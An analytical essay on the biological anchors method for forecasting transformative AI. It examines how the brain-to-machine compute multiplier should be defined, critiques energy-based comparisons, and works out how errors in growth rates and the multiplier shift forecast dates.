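Cotra's model has separate terms for training data, the price of computation and algorithmic progress, so it already accounts for many of the differences between brains and machines. The multiplier should cover only the differences that those terms leave out, and should be measured in the units of the quantity it multiplies. If it scales operations per second, it has to be a ratio of operations per second. If another term already accounts for the extra data that machines need, the multiplier has to exclude that difference.

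Breaking this rule can cause large errors. Suppose a forecaster believes that machines need 1,000 times as many examples as people, and therefore multiplies F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, by 1,000. In the neural network anchors, the scaling law already determines the number of examples, so this belief should not change the training requirement. Instead, the requirement rises by a factor of 1,000^1.8, or about 250,000, because a larger F implies more parameters, which imply more examples.

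| Anchor | Quantity to scale | What other terms supply | Gap left for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | The brain's FLOP/s | Data, horizon length, price, progress after 2020 | Run-time operations per task |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s and the genome's size in bytes | The same | Run-time operations per task, and parameters per byte of genome |
| Lifetime | FLOP in one human lifetime | Price, progress after 2020 | Total operations to learn |
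| Evolution | FLOP in all animal brains | Price, progress after 2020 | Total operations to find a good learner by search |

### Anchors that start from the brain's running speed

In the neural network anchors, the multiplier compares the number of operations a machine needs for a task with the number a brain needs. F is a rate, so the forecaster divides the machine's operations by the number of seconds a person would take. Cotra's factor of ten is such a ratio.

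A model that reasons at length before answering, writing 100 hidden tokens for each visible one, uses 101 times as many operations per task as the same model answering directly, but it has no more parameters. If a forecaster multiplies F by 101 and then derives the parameter count from F, as Cotra did, the training requirement rises about 4,000-fold. If the parameter count is held fixed, the requirement rises at most 101-fold, and less if the model reasons at length in only part of its training. Cotra wrote before such models existed, so her formula uses one number for both operations and parameters, which no longer have to rise together.

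The multiplier also has to describe machines from the forecast's base year. Cotra estimates the computation needed with 2020 methods, then reduces it for each later year. If a forecaster measures the efficiency of 2026 models but leaves the base year at 2020, the forecast counts six years of progress twice. At her assumed rate of one halving every two to three years, this makes the estimated requirement four to eight times too low.

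The genome anchor also takes its parameter count from the size of the genome. That leaves a second gap, because a machine may need many more parameters than the genome has bytes. Cotra gave the parameter count a wide distribution but did not shift its centre, and she noted that a more careful version would compare human designs with the genome.

Her own evidence suggests that this second gap is large. If the video-game learner in her worked example needed only as many parameters as a mouse genome has bytes, and one hour-long example per parameter, training would take 2.7e23 FLOP, or about $2.7 million at 2020 prices (her report gives $2.25 million). Many companies could have afforded that, yet no one had built such a model.

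### Anchors that start from a total

The lifetime anchor has no scaling law, so its multiplier has to cover everything that makes a machine use more operations than a brain to learn: more computation per second of experience, more experience, repeated passes over the same data, and any head start evolution gives a baby. Cotra's figures for existing systems allow a rough check. If a machine uses ten times the brain's computation per second and needs GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of experience, the multiplier is 1,000, the value she chose. With AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes, it is 100,000. She allowed for such values by giving the multiplier a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side.

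Sample efficiency alone would be the wrong measure for the multiplier. For Kimi K2, a forecaster who used the 15,500-fold gap in examples instead of the threefold gap in total operations would overstate training compute by a factor of about 5,000.

For the evolution anchor, the multiplier should compare developers' search methods with natural selection. Cotra left the median unshifted partly because the anchor may undercount evolution's computation, but that is a reason to correct the anchor rather than adjust the multiplier. The anchor also omits the computation needed to simulate an environment for the learners. In video games, the game engine seems to use roughly as much computation as the program that plays, so including the environment might only double the total, but a richer simulated world could require more.

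### Why energy does not belong in either multiplier

Energy per operation affects the price of a training run but not the number of operations it requires, so a forecaster who based the multiplier on energy would count every improvement in chips twice.

Cotra comes close to this mistake when she supports the factor of a thousand with the energy needed to manufacture organs. Christiano estimated that matching a brain takes about twenty V100 chips, at $3,000 each. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, their price would buy 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, while the tissue of a brain contains about 2. The gap is nearly six orders of magnitude, which he reduced to about five. But this comparison is about manufacturing a chip, not training the program that runs on it, and the price of computation already includes the chip. Cotra can therefore use the comparison only as an analogy.

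Energy can still help estimate an anchor. Multiplying the energy available to animals over evolutionary history by the operations a human body or brain performs per joule gives a rough ceiling on the computation evolution used. Two calculations of this kind give 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, somewhat below Cotra's 1e41.

### The argument from other technologies

Energy and mass could also be indirect evidence about the software gap. Christiano compared several human artefacts with their biological counterparts and concluded that the artefacts typically need two to three orders of magnitude more energy or mass for a given level of performance. He estimated that they are a further two to four orders of magnitude worse on manufacturing cost.

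| Artefact | Measure | Orders of magnitude worse than biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 3 |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 |
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar panel | Payback period | 4 |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 |
| V100 chip | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 |
| V100 chip | Manufacturing energy | 4 |
| Photodetector | Overall performance for its power | 3 to 4 |
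| Locomotion | Energy use | 2 |

The step from this table to a multiplier for AI takes several premises.

1. Human artefacts need considerably more energy or mass than biological ones to do the same job.
2. The gap is fairly constant across unrelated domains.
3. A constant gap across such different domains probably reflects how good engineers are at design compared with evolution, rather than anything special about kidneys or eyes.
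4. Evolution designed the brain's way of computing and learning, and engineers design the machine's.
5. So a similar gap should apply to machine learning.

The argument suggests a multiplier of two to three orders of magnitude, or 100 to 1,000. Cotra reached a lower factor of ten by also comparing AI models with animals.

A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) proposed an explanation for the constant gap. Evolution and human engineering search for good designs in very different ways, but one could describe each by a single quantity, its "optimization power", roughly how much of the space of possible designs it effectively covers. As long as both are far from the best possible design, the difference in their results would depend mainly on the difference in optimization power and hardly at all on the domain. The explanation applies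 only to measures that both evolution and engineers were optimizing.

The participant was sketching what a good argument would look like, having earlier called the existing one crazy, and considered its support "very small and fragile". They suggested several ways to strengthen it:

- state the method precisely enough that someone else could choose the same measures
- make the estimates more accurate and compare more artefacts
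- repeat the comparison for 1950 or 2000, to see whether the gap stays similar across domains as technology improves
- explain why the gap should apply to the size of a brain and a network rather than to the computation used to train each

A general gap of 100 to 1,000 raises the lifetime anchor by the same factor, but applying it to F in the neural network anchors raises the training requirement by a factor of 4,000 to 250,000. Comparing organs with machines does not establish where the gap should be applied.

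AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, planned a broader test. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes asking the same questions about many technologies, such as how efficient engineers' designs are when they first match evolution's performance, and how long engineers then take to find a more efficient design. The more similar the answers are across technologies, the more confidently one could apply them to AI.

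### How well the argument holds up

The gap varies considerably between rows. Using the middle of each range, it averages 2.3 orders of magnitude across the nine rows, with a standard deviation of 1.6. One standard deviation either side of the average runs from a factor of about 5 to a factor of about 8,000. The nine rows also come from only seven artefacts.

Individual estimates are rough, as Christiano acknowledged. He calculated that a dialysis machine averages about 170 watts, and guessed from the kidneys' share of body weight that they use about half a watt. But kidneys are unusually active for their weight and use roughly 8% of the body's resting energy, or about 6 watts. This correction reduces the ratio from about 340 to under 30. Some of the table's entries also differ from his calculations. He estimated that an industrial plant for storing energy as fuel takes 20,000 hours to store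 as much energy as was used to build it, compared with 12 hours for a liver. That is a gap of three orders of magnitude, but the table lists two.

How solar panels compare with plants depends on the measure. Panels convert a larger share of sunlight into useful energy, but Christiano assumes a payback period of 4,000 days for a panel and half a day for the fastest-growing water plants, a ratio of 8,000. He derived the panel's figure by converting the price of a solar power plant into the amount of electricity that money would buy. He thought this method could make evolution look better by up to an order of magnitude, because energy is usually a minority of the cost of such things.

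Flight is similar. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. For distance travelled per unit of energy, the best animal was 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine. When the researchers multiplied distance by mass, to account for the weight a heavy airliner moves, the best animal was only two to eight times as efficient.

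A later version reverses even that result. AI Impacts reports that the Zephyr S, a light solar-powered aircraft made by Airbus, is two orders of magnitude more efficient than the wandering albatross, the most efficient animal, when the measure takes mass into account. The figure for the Zephyr is almost certainly too high. At 75 kilograms and 1.49 metres per joule, its drag could be at most about 1/1,100 of its weight, while the ratio for the best gliders is about 1/70. The calculation probably omits most of the solar energy that the aircraft uses in flight. If the Zephyr had the same ratio of drag to weight as the best gliders, its lead over the albatross would be less than a factor of ten.

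Results also depend on which energy losses one counts. In the discussion of *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, one commenter objects to counting energy lost in digestion against the brain, since nobody counts the inefficiency of solar panels against a processor. Counting both or neither would be fair, but either choice changes the ratio.

Another problem is the selection of artefacts, which probably biases the comparison in favour of engineers. Christiano left out most of the liver's functions because nobody understands them well enough to copy, and he worried that this would tend to be true of the hardest things biology does. For many other organs, a device 100 times less efficient would be useless as an implant, so few people have tried to build one. If intelligence is more like the liver than the heart, the average gap in the table is too small.

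Christiano's historical notes give some evidence that technologies similarly far behind evolution in one year can close the gap at different rates. He thought chips had become about three orders of magnitude more efficient since 2000, or one every five years. Solar panels had become about two orders of magnitude cheaper since the 1960s, or about one every 25 years. A table made in 2000 would therefore have put chips four to five orders of magnitude behind the brain, while some of the other rows would have differed much less. Chips have continued to close the gap since his comparison.

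Some of the measures also don't meet the conditions for the optimization-power explanation. A solar panel captures about a fifth of the energy in sunlight, so no design could be more than about five times better. Two designers near a limit will get similar results even if their skill differs greatly. If Cannell is right that the brain is close to the limit for energy per operation, the same applies to chips.

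Evolution may also not have selected for a low number of operations. It favoured animals with low energy needs, small heads and short childhoods. If an extra synaptic event uses very little energy, a brain may use a great many of them, while a developer who pays for each operation looks for ways to use fewer. The ratio of operations could then differ greatly from the ratio of energy, even if evolution and engineers were equally consistent in what they each optimised for.

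Most importantly, none of the rows is about learning algorithms. The V100 comparison measures the efficiency of a chip, which is the same whether the program it runs is good or bad. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's work, 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain "given the right software", which may be very hard to create. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4e17 FLOP/s in 2020, enough for 400 brains by that estimate. But it had no program that could do a person's work, and more efficient chips would not have provided one.

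Defenders of the comparison can accept most of this. Astral Codex Ten notes that the estimates span five orders of magnitude and that solar panels have changed position over time, but still finds the table useful. It suggests that biology usually outperforms engineering, typically by a few orders of magnitude, and that a forecaster can add this margin to the model's error bars. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to know whether to consider a multiplier of ten, a million or a trillion.

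This is a reasonable defence of the table as a prior, a starting estimate for someone with no better evidence. It doesn't justify choosing ten over 1,000. Forecasters also no longer have to rely on the table as heavily as Cotra did, because they can now count the operations machines use on tasks that people also perform. For tasks that language models do as well as people, these counts are much better evidence about run-time efficiency than comparisons involving kidneys or solar panels. The prior still has some use for abilities that machines lack, since there are no operations to count.

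### Is any multiplier informative?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). According to Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast advanced AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more sensible only because people know less about how either one uses it.

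Yudkowsky's historical example is Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who predicted in 1988 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2010. Moravec expected this to take 1e13 FLOP/s. Computers reached that level in 2008, about when he had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's defenders can answer that Moravec ignored the computation needed for training, which her model includes. Yudkowsky replies that this omission only shows how badly such a forecast can go wrong when the forecaster doesn't know how the machine will work.

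Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded to the comparison with watts. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI reliably improved with more power, machines were just approaching the brain's power use, they had begun to manage vision and speech at about that point, and no better measure existed. He thinks computation meets these conditions. More power helps mainly because it allows more computation.

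Karnofsky's reply shows why FLOP is a better measure than watts, but it doesn't establish how large the multiplier is. Performance can rise steadily with computation in machines even if a brain would get ten thousand times more from the same amount. The comparison with insects, which would connect the two scales, is the least precise part of his evidence because it depends on judging whether a program and a bee are equally capable.

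Yudkowsky's other main objection is that developers will probably reach advanced AI through a new method, not by running existing methods more efficiently. He argues that if Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress applied to the past, researchers could have matched the best AI of 2021 with 2006 methods and about 50 times as much computation. They could also have matched the 2019 language model GPT-2 with methods that predate the transformer and about twice the computation. Later experiments support him on the second example, since the extrapolated efficiency gap between the LSTM and the transformer at 1e20 FLOP was about 540-fold, not twofold.

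The history of chess programs offers support to both sides. Christiano, drawing on tests of old and new programs, estimated that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of much more than 1,000. But better software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs would hardly have improved with any realistic amount of extra computation. A ratio between two methods, or between a brain and a machine, is therefore meaningful only at levels of performance that both can reach.

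Some of Cotra's defenders think the brain can still provide a bound. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that growth in computing has driven most progress in AI, partly because researchers with more computation can test more ideas. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy reasoned that if researchers always find the best method soon after they have enough computation for it, machines will match the brain once they have as much computation, or earlier if a method better than the brain's exists. The multiplier could then never be much above one. Kosoy questioned part of this assumption about researchers, and Cotra's factor of ten implies instead that engineers will for some time be worse than evolution at finding good methods.

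In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method similarly. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but thinks the anchors help limit the range of plausible dates. A poorly known multiplier does less damage to a bound than to a single date. But the range is very wide. Yudkowsky reluctantly suggested that the right training anchor lies between a childhood and the whole of evolution, which are 17 orders of magnitude apart.

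His objection is most convincing against a precise multiplier for abilities that machines don't yet have. It is less convincing for tasks that both brains and machines can do, because anyone can count the machine's operations without knowing how it does the task, and the uncertainty in the estimate for the brain is limited to a few orders of magnitude.

### Counting dollars instead

Another proposal is to compare capability per dollar instead of counting operations. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* frames the dispute over the brain's efficiency as a question about which inefficiencies translate into "intelligence per dollar". This measure is attractive because it tracks what developers and their customers spend, and because it combines hardware and software efficiency in one figure.

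It also gives energy a suitably small weight, because energy makes up only about 0.1% of the cost of a human worker. One reply to the essay adds that people use very little of the energy they produce to run brains. A one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 50 million brains use.

But a dollar ratio cannot serve as the multiplier in a model like Cotra's. The model already converts operations into dollars, so a dollar ratio would count the price of computation twice, as an energy ratio does. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Christiano estimated that research and development accounted for about a factor of three in the price of a V100. Buyers also wrote off the cost in about one year because newer chips would soon replace it, whereas he considered five years more reasonable. Together, these factors make the V100's computation look 15 times as expensive as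 its physical efficiency would suggest.

The brain's side of the ratio is even harder to define, because brains have no market price. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy stored in a brain's tissue is worth about 10 cents. A year of full-time work at the Massachusetts minimum wage costs about $28,500, and raising and educating the worker costs far more. Comparing the machine with wages instead of tissue therefore changes the ratio by a factor of several hundred thousand. Wages are the right comparison for an employer deciding whether to use a machine, but they depend on the labour market as well as on how efficiently a brain thinks.

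A forecaster could instead drop the comparison with the brain and track the dollar cost of completing particular tasks. This needs no multiplier, and it works well for predicting when an existing ability will become cheap enough for wide use. It cannot predict when a missing ability will appear, because a task that no machine can perform at any price has no cost trend to extrapolate. Biological anchors have problems, but they are at least an attempt to predict when missing abilities will appear.

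## How mixing the measures moves forecast dates

Putting a multiplier in the wrong place makes the estimated training requirement too high or too low. How far this moves the forecast date depends on how fast developers are approaching the requirement. An error of one order of magnitude moves the date by two and a half years at the growth rates Cotra assumed in 2020, and by about one year at the rates seen since then.

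### From orders of magnitude to years

Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's forecast in 2023. His report for Open Philanthropy splits effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

Effective compute = software × (FLOP per dollar) × (dollars spent)

If effective compute starts at E and grows by a factor g each year, it reaches a requirement R after

t = log10(R/E) / log10(g) years

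An error of f orders of magnitude multiplies R by 10^f, which adds f to the numerator. The date therefore moves by

Date shift = f / log10(g) years

The forecast date moves later if the requirement is too high, and earlier if it is too low. The starting point E and the requirement R both cancel out, so one can calculate the shift without knowing either.

Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithmic progress together give a g of about 2.5. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective puts actual growth at 10.7× a year, with 3.6× from physical computation and a further 3.0× from algorithmic progress.

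In the neural network anchors, an error in the multiplier almost doubles, in orders of magnitude, when carried through to training compute, because a higher F (FLOP per subjective second) also implies more parameters and more examples. An error of f orders of magnitude in F becomes an error of (1 + α)f orders of magnitude in training compute, where α is the exponent in the scaling law relating examples to parameters. Cotra uses α = 0.8 in her worked example, while the later finding that data should grow in proportion to parameters implies α = 1.

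A forecaster might accept Christiano's estimate that chips are 1.5 orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than the brain, but wrongly enter this gap as extra operations. The training requirement would then rise by 2.7 orders of magnitude (about 500-fold) with α = 0.8, or by 3 with α = 1. In the lifetime anchor, which has no scaling law, it would rise by only 1.5.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Neural network anchors, α = 0.8 | Neural network anchors, α = 1 | Lifetime anchor |
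|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Cotra's inputs) | 6.8 years later | 7.5 years later | 3.8 years later |
| 3.6× (physical computation alone) | 4.9 years later | 5.4 years later | 2.7 years later |
| 10.7× (with algorithmic progress) | 2.6 years later | 2.9 years later | 1.5 years later |

The correct shift is zero in every case, because the price of computation already includes the cost of energy. The choice of α changes the answer by less than a year, so the growth rate matters much more.

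### Why late dates move further

The formula assumes constant growth, but growth slows in Cotra's model. If the US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of GDP around 2042. Spending can then grow only as fast as the economy, so g falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. The price of computation stops falling around 2070, which reduces g to about 1.4.

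The next table applies the same energy mistake to the medians of Cotra's three neural network anchors, with algorithmic progress halving the requirement every 2.5 years.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Affordable in | Affordable in, with the energy mistake | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2035 | 2042 | 7 years |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2044 | 2055 | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2058 | 2069 | 11 years |

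These aren't Cotra's own dates, because she combined whole distributions rather than single values. Epoch AI notes that she also capped total algorithmic progress at a level that depends on the anchor. Those caps would move some of the dates even later.

Actual spending may slow much sooner than in her model. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems could cost $140 billion in 2028. Staying on trend would take $770 billion by 2030, which the article calls unlikely unless AI is much more capable by then. Once funding stops rising, physical computation would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4× a year instead of 3.55×. Computation for training might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take 22 years to grow 2,000-fold again.

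If algorithmic progress continued at 3× a year through such a slowdown, the energy mistake would move a forecast by 4.3 years instead of 2.6. But algorithmic progress may depend on computation, since researchers need it for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as physical computation, to about 1.3× a year, the energy mistake would move the forecast by ten years.

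Forecasters also disagree about future growth. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs Cotra's model with growth estimates from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The model then gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas with Cotra's own inputs it reached 50% by 2052. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave only 3.75% by 2070. Slower growth therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Superforecasters must also have expected a higher training requirement than Cotra did, or doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI.

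### The main confusions, in years

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far each way of mixing up the measures moves the forecast date. The last two columns use Cotra's growth rate and the retrospective's, with α = 0.8 where the scaling law applies.

| Confusion | Example | Error in training compute | Shift at 2.5× a year | Shift at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy counted as operations | A 1.5-order energy gap goes into F | 2.7 orders too high | 6.8 years later | 2.6 years later |
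| Data gap added where a scaling law already supplies the data | A 1,000-fold gap in examples goes into F | 5.4 orders too high | 13.6 years later | 5.2 years later |
| Gap in examples used for the gap in total operations | Lifetime anchor uses Kimi K2's 15,500 instead of 3 | 3.7 orders too high | 9.3 years later | 3.6 years later |
| Missing parameters read as missing capability | 1e12 parameters would be enough, but the forecaster requires 1e14 | 3.6 orders too high | 9.0 years later | 3.5 years later |
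| Longer reasoning counted as extra parameters | 100 hidden tokens per visible token also raise the parameter count | 1.6 orders too high | 4.0 years later | 1.6 years later |
| Better software counted twice | The brain figure and the multiplier are both cut tenfold for the same reason | 1.8 orders too low | 4.5 years earlier | 1.7 years earlier |
| Progress since 2020 counted twice | Lifetime multiplier comes from 2026 models, but the base year stays at 2020 | 0.7 or 2.9 orders too low | 1.8 years earlier | 2.8 years earlier |

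Most of these mistakes make a forecast too late, because they count a real weakness of machines twice or count one that doesn't affect training compute. They can also add up. A forecaster who put both the energy gap and the data gap into F would overstate the requirement by 8.1 orders of magnitude and delay the forecast date by 20 years at Cotra's growth rate, or eight years at the faster one.

The example about parameters assumes that the larger model also performs 100 times as many operations, as it would if its design stayed the same. With a mixture of experts, the error would be smaller.

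Counting progress twice is the only mistake in the table that becomes more serious as growth speeds up. If algorithmic progress reduces the requirement by a factor a each year, counting n years of it twice moves the date earlier by

n × log10(a) / log10(g) years

Since algorithmic progress is only one part of g, the shift is always less than n years. For the six years from 2020 to 2026, the shift is 1.8 years at Cotra's rate and 2.8 years at 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives two rates. At the lower one, 16× a year, the shift would be about four years if physical computation also grew 3.6× a year.

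### What went wrong in the 2020 forecast

Cotra's growth inputs can now be checked. Astral Codex Ten finds that she and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but both left out the growing length of training runs. Her inputs imply that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and use 4e26 FLOP. The outside estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, released that year, is 2e26 FLOP.

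Cotra's large error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year and the retrospective puts at 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her forecasting model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, but she assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't work directly on a model that doesn't exist yet, as many had on the image benchmark. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

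Astral Codex Ten argues that the study was misleading in the other direction, because matching AlexNet was an easy target and progress on harder tasks has been much faster. Her adjustment was the smaller part of the problem, because the study's rate of 1.7× a year was already well short of 3×.

To see how much the error matters, take the medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP and correct one input at a time.

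| Inputs | When 3e34 FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| All of Cotra's inputs | 2044 |
| Physical computation grows 3.6× a year from 2025 | 2044 |
| Algorithmic progress is 3× a year from 2020 | 2032 |
| Both corrections | 2030 |

Faster growth in physical computation doesn't change the forecast date on its own. Developers reach the spending ceiling around 2031 instead of 2042, but by 2044 they have the same budget either way. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for 12 of the 14 years by which the date moves forward. But this calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress, and the assumed gain since 2020 reaches about 700,000-fold by 2032. With those limits, a faster annual rate would have brought the date forward by less.

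The retrospective is less clear about what Cotra and Davidson expected overall. It gives 3.6× a year both for the growth they predicted in effective compute and for the actual growth in physical computation. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI data. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5× a year, in line with Cotra's inputs after 2025, and actual growth at about 12× a year.

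According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox found that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the newer growth figures. But Crox also changed the training requirement. He estimated that AI models from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He combined this with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, which reduced the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP.

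| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average, which allows for faster and slower scenarios. The lower requirement matters at least as much as the growth rates, and it depends on an estimate that Crox admits is hard to support with data. Under the date-shift formula, cutting the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude would bring the date forward by 9.3 years at a growth rate of 2.5× a year. Davidson's model gives eight years, which is reasonably close, given that growth in the model also depends on how much research AI has already automated.

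Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, rather than treating them as uncertain or letting them change over time. The model allowed for thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but not for algorithms improving several times faster than she expected. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

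### What the record implies about the multiplier

The multiplier helps set the requirement, while the error in algorithmic progress affects how quickly developers are forecast to approach it. A forecast's growth rate can therefore be too low whether its multiplier is right, too high or too low.

Even someone who knew when a transformative model arrived could not work out the multiplier without also knowing the effective horizon. Suppose that developers train such a model in 2030, when effective compute on the corrected inputs reaches about 1.4e34 FLOP. Cotra's formula gives this total with her multiplier of ten and an effective horizon of about 35 minutes, with a multiplier of one and a horizon of a day and a half, or with a multiplier of 100 and a horizon of about half a minute.

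Astral Codex Ten tries to narrow down the horizon with measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI on tasks ranked by how long they would take a person. AI models can do many tasks that take people hours, so Astral Codex Ten considers a horizon of seconds ruled out. It also finds years unlikely, because companies can divide most projects into shorter pieces. But this equates task length with effective horizon length, which depends on feedback during training. Cotra herself suggested several ways models could learn long tasks from short feedback, such as imitating experts or combining short steps of reasoning, so an hour-long task doesn't imply an hour-long effective horizon.

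When growth is faster, the choice of anchor changes the forecast date less. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that growth closes in about 18 years at 2.5× a year and seven years at 10.7×. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

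Existing models provide more direct evidence about the lifetime anchor. With 3× algorithmic progress a year since 2020, GPT-4.5's 2e26 FLOP comes to about 5e28 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is 50 times the 1e27 that Cotra's factor of a thousand implies. Yet no model has had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so the factor of a thousand looks too low, and with 2020 methods the right value may be above 50,000. This assumes that the rate of progress measured on ordinary language models also applies to a transformative one. If progress towards the abilities that models still lack has been slower, effective compute for those abilities is lower, and the factor of a thousand could still be right.

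### Forecasts without a brain multiplier

Newer forecasts often avoid comparing machines with brains. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps Cotra's three kinds of growth but uses scaling laws to bound the computation needed for a transformative model. The date-shift formula still applies to errors in that bound, but the forecast has no biological quantity to adjust.

Other forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests how this length depends on training compute in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line, with a similar slope in each family. The paper combines this result with OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own projections to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth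 would delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks.

These forecasts depend on other uncertain numbers. The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, has a parameter for how much harder each doubling of coding task length is than the one before. One commenter discussing a critique by the forum writer titotal called this parameter crucial. The forecaster also has to decide how long a task a model must be able to complete to count as transformative. Going from a working day to a month of full-time work takes about 4.4 doublings, and going from a day to a year takes about eight. If task length doubled every six months, choosing a year instead of a month would add nearly two years to the forecast.

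A forecaster could also extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it reached some share of the economy. This requires no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s either, but the forecaster would have to decide what share counts as transformative.
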